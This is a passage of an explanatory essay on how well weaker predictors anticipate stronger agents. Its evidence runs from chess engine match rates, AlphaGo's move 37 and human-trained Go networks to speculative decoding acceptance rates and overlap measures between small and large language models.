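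The Maia experiments showed the same effect in real games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured the gap in winning chances between the best move and the second best. As this gap grew, every Maia and Leela version they compared matched the human move more often. They explain that the only good move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. But Maia's advantage over Leela stayed roughly constant, so comparing two predictors on the same positions seems safer than comparing match rates from different sets of positions.

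Ignoring this problem led to a public accusation at the 2006 world championship match. Veselin Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, claimed that Topalov's opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, played the same moves as the program Fritz suspiciously often. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* lists what the accusation left out, including how long Fritz had spent on each move, how many of the moves were forced, and what matching rate is normal for a top grandmaster. Regan told the University at Buffalo that Kramnik matched the computer on nearly every move in the last half of one game. But most of those moves were forced, and Kramnik's other choices looked human and included a mistake.

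The only good move in a position may be hard to see. A player's match with the program on such a move says far more about the player's strength than a match on an easy one, and *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) notes that methods for detecting cheats rely heavily on these harder matches.

Regan partly deals with ties by also counting how often a player chooses a move that the engine rates equal to its first choice but lists lower down. Regan and Haworth found that people play the first-listed of several tied moves significantly more often than the others. *When is a law natural* (2012), a post by Regan, explains that a move overtakes another in the engine's list only when its value becomes strictly higher, so the first-listed move is usually one that already looked good in a shallower search. People are presumably drawn to it for the same reasons.

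The tendency holds only on average. In the position with the neglected rook move, the engine rated that move equal to a knight move and listed the knight move first, but none of the 911 players chose it.

### One program at different search depths

In all these comparisons, the predictor and the agent differ in style as well as strength. Researchers can remove most of the difference in style by comparing a program with itself. They let it search a position one ply deeper at a time and record when its preferred move changes. The shallower search serves as the weaker predictor and the deeper search as the stronger agent, and the researchers set the gap between them.

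Robert Hyatt and Monroe Newborn ran this experiment in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty, and Heinz (1999) repeated it with DarkThought. DarkThought searched 343 positions to a depth of 14 plies, according to Heinz's *Experimental Results*. Heinz also recorded whether each new first choice was "fresh", meaning that it had not come first at any earlier depth. The following figures come from Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* and cover 130 positions from late middlegames and endgames.

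| Search depth | DarkThought: first choice changed | of which fresh | Crafty: first choice changed | of which fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.0% | 34 of 39 | 30.8% | 30 of 40 |
| 5 | 23.9% | 22 of 31 | 23.9% | 21 of 31 |
| 8 | 21.5% | 10 of 28 | 20.8% | 11 of 27 |
| 11 | 15.4% | 10 of 20 | 12.3% | 10 of 16 |
| 14 | 13.1% | 7 of 17 | 13.9% | 7 of 18 |

A depth-3 search picks the same move as the search one ply shallower about 70% of the time, and a depth-14 search does so about 87% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, the program returns to a move that an earlier search had ranked first. At depth 14, each program chose a new move in only 7 of the 130 positions. These moves are the closest to the intuitive idea of a surprising move, because no shallower search had ranked them first.

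The programs took longer to settle on a move in opening positions. In Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, Crafty's first choice still changed in 19.8% of positions at depth 14. Across all positions, the two programs found a new best move in an average of 16% of searches at depths 11 to 14, and Heinz saw no conclusive sign that the rate was tapering off.

Steenhuisen (2005) used Crafty again, extending the search to 20 plies and also searching 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies. He found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and faster in positions closer to the end of the game. The two results are compatible because Heinz could easily have missed a decline of one or two percentage points per ply. With 343 positions and a rate of 16%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

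These experiments mostly compare searches one ply apart, but their results also put an upper bound on disagreement over larger gaps. If the first choice changes in 16% of positions at each step, a search three plies deeper can disagree in at most 48%, and the true figure will be lower because some changes undo earlier ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues directly compared searches more than one ply apart. They found that Stockfish at depths 9 and 11 agreed relatively often, while versions further apart in strength agreed very rarely.

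So agreement falls as the gap widens, even when the style stays much the same. It should level off eventually. If the rate at which the first choice changes shrinks by a constant fraction with every ply, the expected number of further changes is finite, and beyond some depth almost every first choice is final. The programs in these experiments did not search nearly that deep. Between depths 2 and 14, DarkThought's rate in the 130 late positions fell by about 9% of its value per ply. If this continued, the first choice would still change about 1.4 more times per position after depth 14.

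### Agreement near perfect play

Two nearly perfect players need not agree on every move. Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that an engine's evaluations converge to one of these three values as the search deepens, so small differences between moves disappear. If twelve moves keep a draw, two perfect players who choose among them at random agree only one time in twelve, but they always agree if they follow the same rule for breaking ties. Near perfect play, the agreement rate therefore depends mostly on how players choose among equally good moves.

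*Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* includes a position where this begins to happen. At depth 12, Stockfish 7 rated one of Black's moves about a third of a pawn worse than another, but by depth 21 it rated them exactly equal. Monroe and colleagues met the same limit when they trained networks to predict Leela's choices. They note that the highest possible accuracy is well under 100%, partly because some positions have several best moves and partly because Leela's self-play is somewhat random.

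A near-perfect agent's moves can still baffle an expert who is not near perfect. In 1978, Ken Thompson gave the program Belle a complete table of the endgame of king and rook against king and queen. Players had assumed that the rook must stay close to its king, but the table showed that the side with the rook could often hold out much longer by safely moving it away. Regan recounts that grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against Belle and had 50 moves to capture the rook. He failed the first time, studied the endgame extensively, and succeeded on the 50th move of his second attempt.

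## How surprising superhuman Go moves are to a human-trained network

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. The program included a neural network trained to predict human moves. According to Envisioning's online explainer *Move 37*, this network gave the move a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits of surprise.

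The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. Its makers trained it on positions from human games, each time adjusting it to raise the probability of the move the person had played. AlphaGo then used these probabilities to decide which moves to examine. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), give the rule for a later version, which they call almost identical in this respect to the first AlphaGo. At each step, the search tries the move with the highest value of

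Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result the search has found so far for move a, P(a) is the network's probability, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant. If every move looked equally good, the search would spend about one try in 10,000 on a move like move 37. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, concludes that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability.

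Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, examined DeepMind's data after the match. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes his finding that only a few moves before move 37, AlphaGo had predicted a different move. AlphaGo's own earlier search therefore also predicted move 37 poorly.

With 36 stones already played, about 325 points were empty. A predictor that used no knowledge of Go and gave each of them the same probability would have had 8.3 bits of surprise. The human-trained network did worse because it had learned that people avoid such moves, so it gave this move about a thirtieth of the probability that the uniform predictor would have given it.

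People singled out move 37 because it was remarkable, so it is weak evidence about AlphaGo's average move. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on a language model that predicts Go moves, puts the typical game at about 150 moves. At that length, AlphaGo would make about 375 moves in five games. Suppose that in every position the network gave 50 of the legal moves one chance in 10,000 each. If those forecasts were accurate for human players, a human would play one of these moves in one position out of 200, or about twice in 375 moves. Move 37 also adds less than 0.04 bits to the average over 375 moves. Lee also played a brilliant move, which won him the fourth game.

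### How often strong programs choose a professional's move

The best measure would be the human-trained network's average surprise over all of AlphaGo's moves, including the ordinary ones. The closest published averages measure how often a strong program's first choice matches the move a professional played.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, only by having it play against itself. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-trained network. Yet the self-trained player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

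Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. A difference of 5.3 points is weak evidence for that. The human-trained network's own accuracy was 6.1 points lower on professional games (54.3%) than on KGS games (60.4%). A larger self-trained network, trained for 40 days, chose the professional's move 51.3% of the time, so agreement with humans rose as the program became stronger.

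These percentages also describe the networks without search, and much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. The larger network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, while the full program reached 5,185. The full program's agreement rate could be quite different.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a larger difference. They trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014, and it correctly predicted 57.8% of the moves in games from 2015 and 2016. They also tested three versions of KataGo, a leading open-source program that also learned by self-play, ranging from upper-amateur to superhuman strength. The small version chose the same move as the player about 35% of the time, and the two larger ones 43%. The figures don't show agreement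 peaking near professional strength and dropping beyond it, as it should have if it simply fell with distance from that strength, but three versions are too few to rule out such a peak.

The two self-trained networks predicted the professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network, but they were better at predicting who would win those games. Silver and colleagues measured the squared error of each network's forecast of the winner, on a scale where calling every game even scores 0.25. The human-trained network's error was 0.207, and the self-trained networks' errors were 0.177 and 0.180.

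### Professionals after AlphaGo

Human expectations changed once professionals could study superhuman programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. They defined decision quality as

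100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. If we treat each professional's move as a guess at what KataGo would play, this is probably the best available average for how well humans predict a superhuman player. However, it covers only the early part of the game and only positions that humans reached.

Decision quality barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also recorded the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the collection. That move normally comes later as the collection grows, but after 2016 it came sooner. On its own, this measure of novelty is little evidence of skill, since 99% of games differed from all earlier ones by move 21.

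The two measures are more informative together. Before superhuman programs, a novel move was on average 0.61 percentage points of win rate worse than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the move number. After these programs appeared, familiar moves were 0.60 points better than before and novel moves 1.11 points better, which reduced the difference between them to about 0.09. The same degree of unfamiliarity was therefore a much weaker sign of a worse move than it had been.

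Shin and colleagues tested whether players had just memorised KataGo's recommended moves by removing every move that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining 60% showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, where almost every position is new, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommended line. Memorising whole sequences can't explain these results. But players could still have learned which kinds of moves KataGo rates highly, and a study that uses KataGo to judge moves would count that as improvement.

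The change may have begun before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension", or how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals now play at a tension close to that of Leela Zero, a superhuman program. But random play produces the highest tension for most of the game, and among amateurs tension falls as skill rises, so Cerioli and colleagues treat it as a measure of how players make decisions rather than how strong they are.

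The one-in-10,000 figure is therefore specific to its time. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes KataGo HumanSL, a network that predicts human Go moves from the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game. Researchers could use it to estimate how likely a professional would have been to play move 37 in 2015 and how likely one would be today. Any difference would come from changes in how humans play, since the AlphaGo of 2016 has not changed.

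### Teaching grandmasters to predict AlphaZero

A direct way to test whether people can predict a superhuman agent's moves is to try teaching them to. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a study of Go, found that seeing an AI's reasoning seems to improve human decisions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran an experiment with four top chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

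They first looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and humans did not. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had searched and rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line and involved as few of the network's units as possible. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play such positions and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

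In one resulting puzzle, White is attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, although it is slow and seems to let Black recover.

The grandmasters solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then tried new ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the share of puzzles in which each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

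| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the whole experiment, so the fourth grandmaster's gain may amount to a single puzzle, and practice or luck could account for part of the others' gains. The low scores before teaching also don't show how predictable AlphaZero usually is, because the researchers chose positions that involved ideas missing from human games, much as commentators singled out move 37.

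Still, a few dozen puzzles removed part of the grandmasters' surprise in very little time. The puzzles almost certainly didn't bring them anywhere near AlphaZero's strength, so their ability to predict its moves in these positions improved much faster than their play could have.

### Gaining strength while staying close to human play

Jacob and colleagues approached the question from the other side by making a human-like program stronger. They took their network trained on professional Go games and added a short search of 50 steps per move. The search approximately chooses the probabilities π that maximise

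Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

where τ is the human-trained network's forecast and Q(a) is the estimated result of move a. The KL term is the excess surprise of somebody who uses π to predict a player who follows τ. A large λ keeps the program close to human habits, and a small one lets it follow its own estimates. In practice the researchers adjusted λ through the constant c in the search rule.

| Setting | Professionals' moves named | Average surprise at professionals' moves | Games won against the network alone | Equivalent Elo lead |
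|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 57.8% | 2.00 bits | – | – |
| c = 10 | 58.1% | 1.96 bits | 73.2% | 175 |
| c = 5 | 58.3% | 1.96 bits | 80.5% | 246 |
| c = 2 | 58.5% | 1.96 bits | 87.6% | 340 |
| c = 1 | 58.1% | 2.01 bits | 94.6% | 497 |
| c = 0.5 | 57.1% | 2.13 bits | 96.4% | 571 |

(The surprise figures are converted from natural logarithms, and the Elo leads follow from the win rates.)

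With c = 2, the program gained about 340 rating points and predicted 0.7 percentage points more of the professionals' moves. With c = 1, it gained almost 500 points with almost no loss of predictive accuracy. Only the strongest setting predicted humans clearly worse than the network alone. Less random move selection doesn't explain the rating gains, because the win rates were similar when both players almost always chose their most likely moves. The researchers found the same pattern in chess using the Maia networks.

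The likely reason is that professionals search too. A network that chooses moves without search misses some of what they find by reading ahead, and a little search recovers it. But here search was improving play towards human strength. Earlier Go networks of this kind had not got past mid-expert level online, and Jacob and colleagues did not test their program against people. Search may not improve both strength and prediction beyond the level of the best humans, because there are no stronger humans whose moves it could help predict.

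The table's figures also measure surprise in the opposite direction from the 13.3 bits for move 37, because the program is the predictor and the humans are the agents. The two directions can give very different results. Suppose a program always plays a move that humans choose a quarter of the time. The program's move has a surprise of 2 bits under a calibrated human-trained network, but any other move by a human has infinite surprise under the program's own probabilities. Jacob and colleagues had to smooth the search's probabilities to avoid infinite surprise, because the search sometimes never tried the move that a professional had played.

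For the board game Diplomacy, they penalized the excess surprise of a human-trained predictor at the program's moves, which is the direction that matters for move 37. They proved that in the long run this quantity is at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward and λ is the penalty's weight. The guarantee is loose, allowing up to 14.4 bits per turn when rewards are between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1. But at that setting the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty. Diplomacy has seven players who move at the same time, so a good move depends on what the others are likely to do, and a program that doesn't account for human habits will predict their moves poorly.

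In a two-player game like Go, a superhuman program gets no such benefit from human habits, but it may not need to depart from them often. The human-trained network's surprise at professional moves averaged 2.00 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. If a program always played the best move, and the network always gave that move at least a 25% chance, the program would be no more surprising than a professional. It would win by avoiding the worse moves that humans choose when they don't play the best one. In chess, a network trained on weak players' games outplayed all of them by choosing their most popular moves.

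A program that represents positions in unfamiliar ways may still play familiar moves. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. They call the deeper representations alien, but this finding does not show how often a human would have picked the same move.

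Move 37 shows that AlphaGo sometimes played moves that humans wouldn't consider, but not that its strength depended on them. A direct test would bar a superhuman program from playing any move that a human-trained network gives less than, say, a 1% chance, and measure how many rating points the program loses.

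## How well a small language model anticipates a larger one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws the next one from that distribution. Speculative decoding, a common method of speeding up large models, compares these probabilities with a smaller model's at every step. It therefore provides an average over all of the stronger agent's actions, which AlphaGo's games do not.

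Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, described the method. A large model often spends more time moving its parameters through memory than doing arithmetic, so checking several tokens at once takes hardly longer than producing one. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, often about five. The larger target model computes its own probabilities for all these positions in a single run, then goes through the proposals in order. If the draft gave token x the probability q(x) and the target gives it p(x), the target accepts the token with probability

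min[1, p(x) / q(x)]

At the first rejection, the target discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft gave less probability than the target did, in proportion to p(x) − q(x). If the target accepts every proposal, it adds one more token of its own. Here the draft is the predictor and the target is the agent.

### Why the acceptance rate equals the overlap

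The draft proposes x with probability q(x), so the chance that it proposes x and the target accepts it is

q(x) · min[1, p(x) / q(x)] = min[p(x), q(x)]

Adding this up over all tokens gives

acceptance probability = Σ min[p(x), q(x)] = overlap = 1 − total variation distance.

Suppose the target gives three tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the draft gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. The draft proposes A 80% of the time and the target accepts it three times out of four, so A appears 60% of the time. In the 20% of cases where A is rejected, B always replaces it, because B is the only token to which the draft gave too little probability. This raises B's share from 10% to 30%. The final text has exactly the target's probabilities however bad the draft is, but a bad draft makes the process slower.

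If each proposal independently has the same chance α of acceptance, a round of γ proposals yields (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average. With an overlap of 0.8 and five proposals, this is 3.7 tokens for each run of the large model. Engineers want to know how many tokens each run yields, so they measure overlap routinely and on a large scale.

### Agreement can fall while overlap stays the same

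Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, recorded about 1.78 million rounds of five proposals each. The target was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solving 500 mathematics problems, and each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models served as the draft. For the first 100 problems, Meng also varied the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities as it rises. The figures below are for a draft from the target's own family. "Agreement" is the share of the draft's proposals that were the target's most likely token. The last two columns cover only words that signal a change of course in the reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "check".

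| Temperature | Agreement, all tokens | Overlap, all tokens | Agreement, "wait" etc. | Overlap, "wait" etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.707 | 0.785 |
| 0.6 | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.636 | 0.802 |
| 0.9 | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.520 | 0.809 |

At the higher temperature, agreement fell by 8 percentage points and overlap by only 1. The draft's probabilities matched the target's almost as well as before, although the target would seem much harder to predict if we measured only agreement.

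The two measures can diverge when a model's top two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the target gives "wait" a probability of 0.51 and "so" 0.49, and the draft gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their first choices differ, so the draft scores zero when only first choices are compared, but the overlap is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. If instead the target gives the two tokens 0.99 and 0.01 and the draft gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their first choices match, but the overlap is only 0.52.

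A higher temperature produces more near-ties, but it doesn't change the order of a model's scores in any given context, because it divides them all by the same number. Meng's statement that it "perturbs rankings" therefore cannot be right for any given context. A higher temperature does make the draft model propose its own first choice less often, because the draft model draws its proposals at random. Two identical models that both give the leading token 70% at a temperature of 1 would give it 94% at 0.3 and 72% at 0.9. Agreement, as Meng counts it, would drop from 94% to 72% between those two temperatures, although each model predicts the other perfectly and the overlap is 1 throughout.

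Overlap therefore passes the test that mere randomness should not count as unpredictability, and agreement fails it. Agreement can also rise without the target accepting more tokens. When Meng trained the draft further on reasoning text, agreement on words like "wait" rose from 0.645 to 0.709, but the number of tokens accepted per round did not increase.

### Total variation, KL divergence and changed choices

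Many comparisons of language models report only the KL divergence, the predictor's excess surprise. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested whether this number indicates how many first choices differ. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models by rounding parameters, deleting some of them, removing layers or adding noise. Each copy and its original then scored the same text, so their predictions were always based on the same preceding words.

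The share of positions where the first choice changed was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. For 95% of the copies, the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation distance of 0.10 therefore means about one first choice in ten has changed. This relationship holds for averages but not for individual tokens. In the near-tie example, the first choice changed at a distance of only 0.02, a ratio of 50.

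Felicio derives the ratio from a simple case in which only two tokens compete at each position and the alteration shifts the gap between their scores by a small amount d, equally often in either direction. The first choice changes only if the gap was smaller than d and the shift favours the runner-up. If small gaps occur with density ρ, this happens at a share ρd/2 of positions. The total variation distance at one position is about d · p(1 − p), where p is the leading token's probability, and its average over evenly spread gaps is also ρd/2. At a few near-ties the first choice changes although the overlap barely falls, and these balance the many positions where the overlap falls but the first choice stays the same. Real text departs from this case in two ways that roughly cancel out.

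KL divergence has no such fixed relation to changed choices. For small alterations, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, while the number of changed choices grows in proportion to the shift. Within one model and one kind of text, the number of changed choices therefore follows the square root of the average KL divergence. But averaging squares gives extra weight to the few positions where the models differ most. Suppose copy 1 has a KL divergence of 0.01 at every position, while copy 2 has 0.16 at one position in ten and zero elsewhere. Copy 2 has the higher average, 0.016 against 0.010, but copy 1 changes 2.5 times as many choices if changed choices are proportional to the square root of KL divergence at each position.

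Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and different texts, where one copy had clearly changed more choices than the other. In 10.8% of the pairs, KL divergence was wrongly lower for the copy that had changed more choices. The error rate for total variation was 1.3%. When both copies came from the same model and the same text, the error rate for KL divergence was only 0.2%.

Felicio also tested 20 smaller draft models that were related to their targets but, unlike altered copies, had their own training. Total variation predicted how often a draft's first choice differed from its target's with an average error of 3.6%, while KL divergence had an error of 12.5% even after calibration on the same task. The ratio is less dependable on unfamiliar material. For one new model writing code, the median ratio was 0.91.

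Overlap is therefore the better measure for comparing how often a predictor goes wrong on different agents or kinds of text, but it is a poor measure of how badly the predictor goes wrong. Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, shows that a token the draft has almost ruled out can reduce overlap by at most the probability the target gives it. Suppose the target gives a token a probability of 1%. If the draft gives it one chance in a thousand, the token reduces overlap by 0.009 and adds 0.03 bits to the KL divergence. If the draft gives it one in a billion, the token reduces overlap by 0.010 and adds 0.23 bits. Finding rare actions like AlphaGo's move 37, to which the predictor gave almost no chance, requires measuring surprise, because overlap is nearly the same whether the predictor gives an action a low probability or a near-zero one.

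### Whether a wider gap lowers the overlap

Leviathan and colleagues measured how much the predictions of draft models of several sizes overlap with those of three large models. The figures below are for ordinary sampling. T5-XXL has 11 billion parameters and LaMDA, a dialogue model, has 137 billion.

| Target and task | Smallest draft | Middle draft | Largest draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, translation | 0.62 (77 million) | 0.68 (250 million) | 0.71 (800 million) |
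| T5-XXL, summaries | 0.53 (77 million) | 0.55 (250 million) | 0.56 (800 million) |
| LaMDA, dialogue | 0.57 (100 million) | 0.71 (2 billion) | 0.74 (8 billion) |

Larger drafts predict better, but the gains are small. Making LaMDA's draft 80 times larger raised the overlap by 17 percentage points, and making T5's draft ten times larger raised it by 3 points on summaries. *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* (2025) similarly finds that acceptance improves with the logarithm of the draft's capacity and of the amount of its training text.

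These experiments change the predictor, whereas a clean test would keep it fixed and strengthen the agent. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026) come closest to this in *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, which uses ten draft models and 13 target models of 13 to 110 billion parameters. They estimated each pair's acceptance rate from the number of tokens the target accepted. The table shows some of their results for two fixed draft models, one from Meta's older OPT family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

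| Target | OPT draft, 125 million | Qwen2.5 draft, 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Larger targets were about 12 points easier to predict among the OPT models, but 1 to 3 points harder among the Qwen2.5 models. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog conclude that acceptance rates don't consistently rise or fall with the target's quality. A formula they fitted to all the pairs gives lower acceptance rates for better targets, but this probably reflects the difference between the old OPT models and the newer ones, because the trend within OPT is the opposite.

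Repetition may partly explain why OPT is so predictable. Felicio notes that models without instruction training tend to loop when they always choose the most likely token. Meng found that on 46 of the 500 problems, the target model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space, and all 46 answers were wrong. The draft model predicted these repetitive passages almost perfectly, with an acceptance rate near 0.99.

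Overlap cannot show which of two models is stronger, because the sum of min[p(x), q(x)] stays the same when p and q are swapped. By this measure, the two models predict each other equally well in any given context. *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) swapped the roles of two Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. When the larger model drafted, the smaller model accepted slightly fewer tokens, although the proposals were of higher quality. The swap also changed which model's text the two were continuing, which may explain the small difference.

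Surprise does depend on which model is predicting, so a series of small models' average surprise at text by larger and larger ones would be more informative. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog report perplexities, but for a standard set of test passages, not for the targets' own writing. Acceptance rates do at least set a minimum for excess surprise. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

excess surprise ≥ 2 · (1 − overlap)² / ln 2 bits.

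The smallest LaMDA draft model's overlap of 0.57 thus implies an average excess surprise of at least 0.53 bits per token on the 137-billion-parameter model's text. The largest draft model's overlap of 0.74 implies at least 0.20 bits. Overlap sets no upper limit on the average, because a few tokens to which the draft model gave almost no probability could make it arbitrarily large.

Many of the misses are probably near misses, in which the larger model picks one of the small model's next most likely tokens. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, Kumar, Dao and May (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter draft model to guess what a 70-billion-parameter target model would write when it rejected the draft's token. The guesses were the draft model's next most likely tokens. They included the target's choice up to 90% of the time, and the share they missed fell steadily as the list of guesses grew longer.

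### Family resemblance

Meng's two drafts are both Qwen models with the same number of parameters, but only one had learned, like the target, from text written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The target accepted an average of 3.94 of every five tokens from that draft and 2.67 from the other. On words like "wait" and "however", the overlap was 0.788 for the R1-trained draft and 0.444 for the other. The drafts may also differ in mathematical skill, which could explain part of the gap. Still, familiarity with a style of reasoning seems to matter more than a large change in size, since the LaMDA drafts differed by only 17 points across their whole range of sizes.

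A powerful model can also predict an unrelated one poorly. Bachmann and colleagues had the 405-billion-parameter Llama check answers written by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of its time. Llama accepted only about two tokens before the first mismatch, which corresponds to an agreement rate of about two thirds if mismatches are independent. It also rejected many tokens in well-edited Wikipedia summaries. The rejected text was often good but differed from what Llama would have generated.

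Resemblance between models from different developers grows as they become more capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 models to multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement would have been misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

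similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers. For example, if two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, their similarity is 0.28.

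Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Because the compared models were about equally accurate, the result shows how similarity changes with the level of capability, not with the gap between two models. It still counts against the idea that models become more idiosyncratic as they improve. A capable model from another company may be a better guide to a new model's errors than one would expect given their different origins.

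Resemblance between models can also distort measurements of the capability gap. Researchers often have one model grade another's answers, and Goel and colleagues found that the nine graders they tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. If researchers measure capability by a model's grades, an agent that resembles the grader will seem both more capable and more predictable.

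### Easy tokens and decisive ones

Most tokens are easy to predict. Leviathan and colleagues also tried a draft that was just a table of which token tends to follow which, and its overlap with the 11-billion-parameter translation model was 0.19. In Meng's experiment, both drafts had an acceptance rate of at least 0.93 for numbers and mathematical operators. In *Flatter Tokens Are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training*, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a draft learns very little from positions where the target gives one token nearly all the probability. When they trained a draft on only the half of the data with the most uncertain positions, the speed-up was within 4% of what the full data gave. An average over all tokens therefore consists mainly of cases where almost any predictor would do well.

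*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared 7.6 million tokens written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with what a related 1.5-billion-parameter model would have written at each point. The two models' top choices differed at 10.8% of the tokens. For each difference, the larger model continued the sentence from both versions, and another model judged whether the meaning had changed. Many differences were trivial, such as "let us" instead of "let's". The models' differences changed the meaning or the reasoning at only 4.9% of all tokens.

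Measured by agreement rate, the small model predicts the large one 89% of the time. But a typical response was about 3,600 tokens long and contained almost 180 points where the small model would have taken the reasoning in a different direction. When the two models worked separately on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, their final answers differed on 45% of the questions, and the large model was almost five times as accurate.

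Equal numbers of changed tokens can also have very different effects. Felicio compared two ways of deleting parameters from the same model. Both changed nearly the same share of its first-choice tokens on a set of mathematics problems, but one lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points and the other raised it by about 5.

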